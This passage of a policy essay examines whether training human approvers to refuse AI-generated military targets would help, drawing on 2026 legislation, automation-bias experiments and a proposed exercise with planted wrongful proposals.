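Lawmakers have tried to strengthen the human role. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which Representative Beyer introduced in the House in July, would make the Pentagon identify the person responsible for each use of force that involves AI. For the first five years, an operator or commander would also have to check each target against a source not generated solely by AI. The bill exempts missile defense. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that the bill would put human oversight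 into federal law. But for lethal force it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," and because of the "or," the Pentagon could comply without giving anyone a veto.

Several Senate bills from May and June 2026 have a similar gap. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that nearly all require some form of human control, but none specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to require enough time and information for "genuine judgment," and noted that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

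British police who use live facial recognition have a clearer power to refuse, although they are usually approving a conversation, not an attack. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, describes a camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a possible match. The officer compares the two images and decides whether they show the same person. If the officer wrongly accepts a match, talking to the person can reveal the mistake, and the alert becomes what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls a "confirmed false alert." This differs from a missile strike, which an approver can't correct afterward.

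### Refusing compared with persuading

A script such as PACE helps a junior get someone else to act. To veto, approvers only have to withhold their own consent, which should be easier. But in the experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, medical students only had to refuse to cut, and their willingness to do so still depended heavily on whether the surgeon had invited questions.

If the approver does nothing, the result depends on the system. With a "human in the loop," the weapon waits for approval, so hesitation delays the strike. With a "human on the loop," the weapon can act unless the operator intervenes. Another Just Security article matches this arrangement to the Pentagon's operator-supervised weapons. An operator on the loop is like a first officer whose captain is flying too low, because the danger continues if either does nothing.

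An approver in the loop has an advantage that pilots lack. An aircraft keeps descending while the first officer works through PACE, but a strike can wait while an approver asks questions, unless the target is about to move or troops are under attack. A script for approvers could therefore begin by holding the proposal:

1. Hold: "I'm holding this target. When did someone last check what the building is used for?"
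2. Explain: "The last check was years ago, and I can't tell from this image whether civilians use it."
3. Set a condition: "I need a current image and a second source before I can approve it."
4. Refuse: "I do not approve this target." The approver then records the reason and reports it to someone outside the commander's team.

The greater difficulty is that the approver and the commander may want different things. A captain wants to land safely, so a first officer who shows that the aircraft is too low gives him a reason to stop. A commander may be willing to risk some error to destroy a target. In Kahn and colleagues' account of Lavender, the errors reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. An approver who refused a target as too uncertain would be opposing the commander's policy, and pointing out the uncertainty would not help because the commander already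 knew about it. Pilots who stay silent also share the danger, whereas nurses and approvers usually do not.

An approver who believes what a yellow box shows also has no objection to raise, even if a course has taught them well how to refuse.

### How often people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. In an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flying task. Half had an automated aid that told them what to do, and it gave six false instructions. These students knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all of them.

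These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They estimated that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, but 94 percent were. Pilots in related research also acted against their stated views. According to Aviation Today (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire. An approver who reports a healthy distrust of AI may likewise accept its recommendation.

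Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A course that made approvers reject advice indiscriminately could therefore increase their errors.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments closer to the approver's decision. In the first, 135 people saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

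When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and their decision about killing 62 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent at first to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. Lack of time does not explain the reversals, because participants could look at the image for as long as they liked. But they could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol had disappeared.

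Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, because nobody had told the participants that the robot was guessing. If two observers make independent errors, someone who is right 72 percent of the time should give way to one who is right more often. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people trusted its competence and were not just deferring to authority. Participants who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it than those who switched (66 versus 49 out of 100). Both results suggest that an approver with better evidence would resist more often, even without a script.

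In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets, who will soon be officers, 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

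In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Even the higher figures probably understate how often people gave way. The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted a cadet's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that it included all the advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include cadets who had no correct answer to give up because they were already wrong when the AI agreed with them.

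The same problem affects the most alarming result on mistaken vetoes. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. If the analysis included all the advice, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of mistaken rejection could be much lower.

### Whether training or experience reduces the bias

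The cadets' better results are encouraging for military training, but they do not show that training was the cause. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, knew more about AI than the public, and did the task three years later. They also changed their answers less often than the public after advice from a human analyst, so they may have been harder to sway in general. However, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told it was still in testing, which suggests good judgment. The public made almost no distinction between the two.

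An experiment that varied training gives stronger evidence. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), training about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine gives no warning. Crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss such problems. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same study and adds that the instructors encouraged participants to verify the system's output. It also cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

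An approver can make both kinds of error on a single proposal. If the software labels a school as a military building, accepting the label is a commission error. If a database contains a warning about the school but the software does not display it, failing to look for the warning is an omission error. Training that reduces only commission errors would leave approvers dependent on what the screen shows, and adding a second approver at the same screen might not help.

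Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

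CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and identifies an organization's processes and policies, as well as its training, as influences on automation bias. Approvers who learned to check in a course may stop doing so if their unit rewards speed.

None of these experiments trained anyone to object to a superior. O'Donovan and McAuliffe did review training in speaking up, but their review covers healthcare staff. The case for giving approvers graded assertiveness training therefore depends on combining evidence about people who challenge a human senior with evidence about people who check a machine.

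### What a doubling of objections would achieve

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of evidence need to go together. The share of wrongful proposals that an approver stops is:

share stopped = share noticed × share of those objected to × share of objections that succeed

Suppose training raises the second factor, the rate of speaking up, from 38 to 78 percent. Nurses spoke up at those rates before and after training in the meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues. The rates for noticing and success are invented.

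| Share of wrongful proposals noticed (invented) | Share of objections that succeed (invented) | Stopped without training | Stopped with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 1.9 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 percent, a true veto | 3.8 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 15.2 percent | 31.2 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 percent, a true veto | 30.4 percent | 62.4 percent |

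Training doubles the share of wrongful proposals stopped in every row, but in the first row it stops just two more in every hundred, and 96 percent still go ahead. Raising the share noticed from 10 to 80 percent without training would stop 15.2 percent, almost four times as many as training alone. In the last row, where approvers have good information and a real veto, training stops 32 more in every hundred.

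The calculation treats the three factors as independent, which they probably aren't. Holbrook's participants held to their answers more often when they were confident, so better information might also make approvers more willing to object. Training could also improve noticing, because people who know how to refuse have more reason to look for grounds to do so. Both effects would make training more useful than it appears in the table. But the nurses' gain came from comparisons without a control group, so it probably overstates the effect of training.

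### How practice, a trigger and a duty could help

Approvers get a lot of practice accepting proposals. The targeter Manson described may have clicked "accept" hundreds of times for each refusal he had to justify. Training could have approvers practice holding a proposal, naming the missing evidence and refusing again after a commander presses them. The experiment by Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker suggests that a lecture on the importance of human judgment would not be enough.

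A fixed trigger could help even more, because it reduces how much the approver has to notice. An approver may be unable to prove the AI wrong in three minutes, but can quickly see that the only evidence comes from AI or that the last human check is too old. The House bill's requirement for a second source would create such a trigger if units told approvers to refuse any target that lacked a second source. Bad conditions could be another trigger. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

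The trigger also changes what a refusal means to the commander, because an approver who says "this target has no second source" is only following a procedure. A duty to object, like the one in the old American Airlines rule, would have the same effect. Formal doctrine has been slow to provide such instructions, but The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, has published five draft procedures that units could adapt for AI targeting in the meantime.

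Training could therefore help most where approvers already have usable information and the authority to refuse, but accept out of habit, haste or deference to the commander's rank. The training costs little compared with the weapons, and approvers could practice on the software they use at work.

### Why approvers might still accept

Many approvers may not have enough time or evidence to judge a target. Someone with a few seconds to assess an unexplained yellow box can only guess, and training them to refuse doesn't give them more of either. If every target looks equally uncertain, an assertive approver has to refuse nearly all of them or choose at random.

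Assertiveness training would not help approvers who never see the information that would justify a veto. That may have been the case in the missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share information.

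The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report of a different failure. Three sources said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. In this account, people raised the concern and their superiors overrode it. Both accounts could be true, since one person's note can go missing while others give a general warning. Just Security points out that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon had not published a completed investigation when Just Security wrote. Still, neither account describes an approver who saw the problem and lacked the words to refuse.

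A commander may also respond to a refusal by giving the approver a poor evaluation, moving them to other work or sending the same target to a more agreeable colleague. None of the automation bias experiments included such consequences. If some people are more willing to refuse than others, and commanders reassign those who do, the group of approvers will become steadily more compliant, and training would help commanders identify whom to remove.

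A military can also replace the approver with software. A Palantir executive told Rozouvan that the company's system could adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting," within the law. If vetoes slow an operation, a commander may ask for fewer points at which anyone can veto. Protection from reprisal would help approvers who might be punished for a veto, but a rule that keeps a human approver in place would have to come from above the commander.

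These obstacles are more serious than the ones that limit cockpit training. A first officer can usually read the same instruments as the captain and probably won't be fired over a go-around. Training approvers who lack information or a real veto could even do harm by making human approval look like a stronger safeguard than it is.

### A test with planted proposals

An armed force could settle much of this in an exercise, without anyone firing a weapon. It would recruit people who review targets as part of their work and have them use a realistic copy of the software for several hours. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups with equal training time:

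- Ordinary practice with the software.
- Training about automation bias and how to check proposals.
- The same training in a shorter form, plus practice in refusing with a script and a fixed trigger.

A comparison of the last two groups would show what practice in refusing adds. Schmutz's hygiene experiment used a similar comparison.

The researchers would plant a few wrongful proposals among many legitimate ones. About five in every hundred would be low enough to keep participants from expecting an error each time. Realism matters here because, as Kahn and colleagues note from earlier research, people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. The wrongful proposals should differ in where the evidence is:

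| Evidence against the strike | What a refusal would show |
|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | The approver looked and was willing to refuse |
| In another database that the approver can open | The approver went looking for it |
| Missing, with no recent human check | The approver applied the trigger |
| Nowhere the approver can reach, with every required check apparently complete | Probably a guess |

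The software would record what each person opened, how long they looked at it and whether they approved. These records would help researchers distinguish people who never found the evidence from those who found it and approved anyway, which they could not do from a count of vetoes alone. A confederate playing the commander would press for approval in a randomly chosen half of the cases. After some refusals, the confederate would offer the same target to a second participant, so that researchers could count both the vetoes and the strikes that went ahead despite them.

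Mistaken vetoes need the same attention. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrongful, and trained approvers notice 80 percent of these and refuse 78 percent of those they notice. They would correctly refuse about 12. If they also refused 5 percent of the 980 legitimate proposals, they would make 49 mistaken vetoes, so about four in five refusals would be wrong. A commander who saw that record might start to ignore all refusals.

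Some mistaken vetoes may be acceptable if vetoes prevent civilian deaths, particularly if a refusal only delays a strike until someone has checked the target. Others could leave soldiers exposed to an attack. Overruling a machine can also kill civilians. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. The researchers should therefore include some legitimate but unusual targets and report both mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals. The College of Policing similarly measures the accuracy of facial recognition technology and the human decision together.

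The number of participants needed would depend on how much approvers can see. If they notice 80 percent of wrongful proposals and training has the effect seen in the nurses, refusals would rise from 30 to 62 percent. If each person were shown one planted proposal, fewer than 40 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise. If approvers notice only 10 percent, refusals would rise from 4 to 8 percent, and each group would need more than 500 people for the same chance. A small trial with a poor display could therefore miss the effect even if training had doubled people's willingness to refuse.

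The researchers should repeat the test about six months later, with new proposals, in an exercise that the unit has announced for another purpose. By then, participants will have accepted many more targets at work, and some may have learned how their commanders treat a refusal.

Real operations could provide another check. The House bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress how far its new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. If the Pentagon reported no delays across thousands of targets, that would suggest approvers almost never refuse. If it reported more, people outside the chain of command would need to review each case to establish whether the approver had been right.
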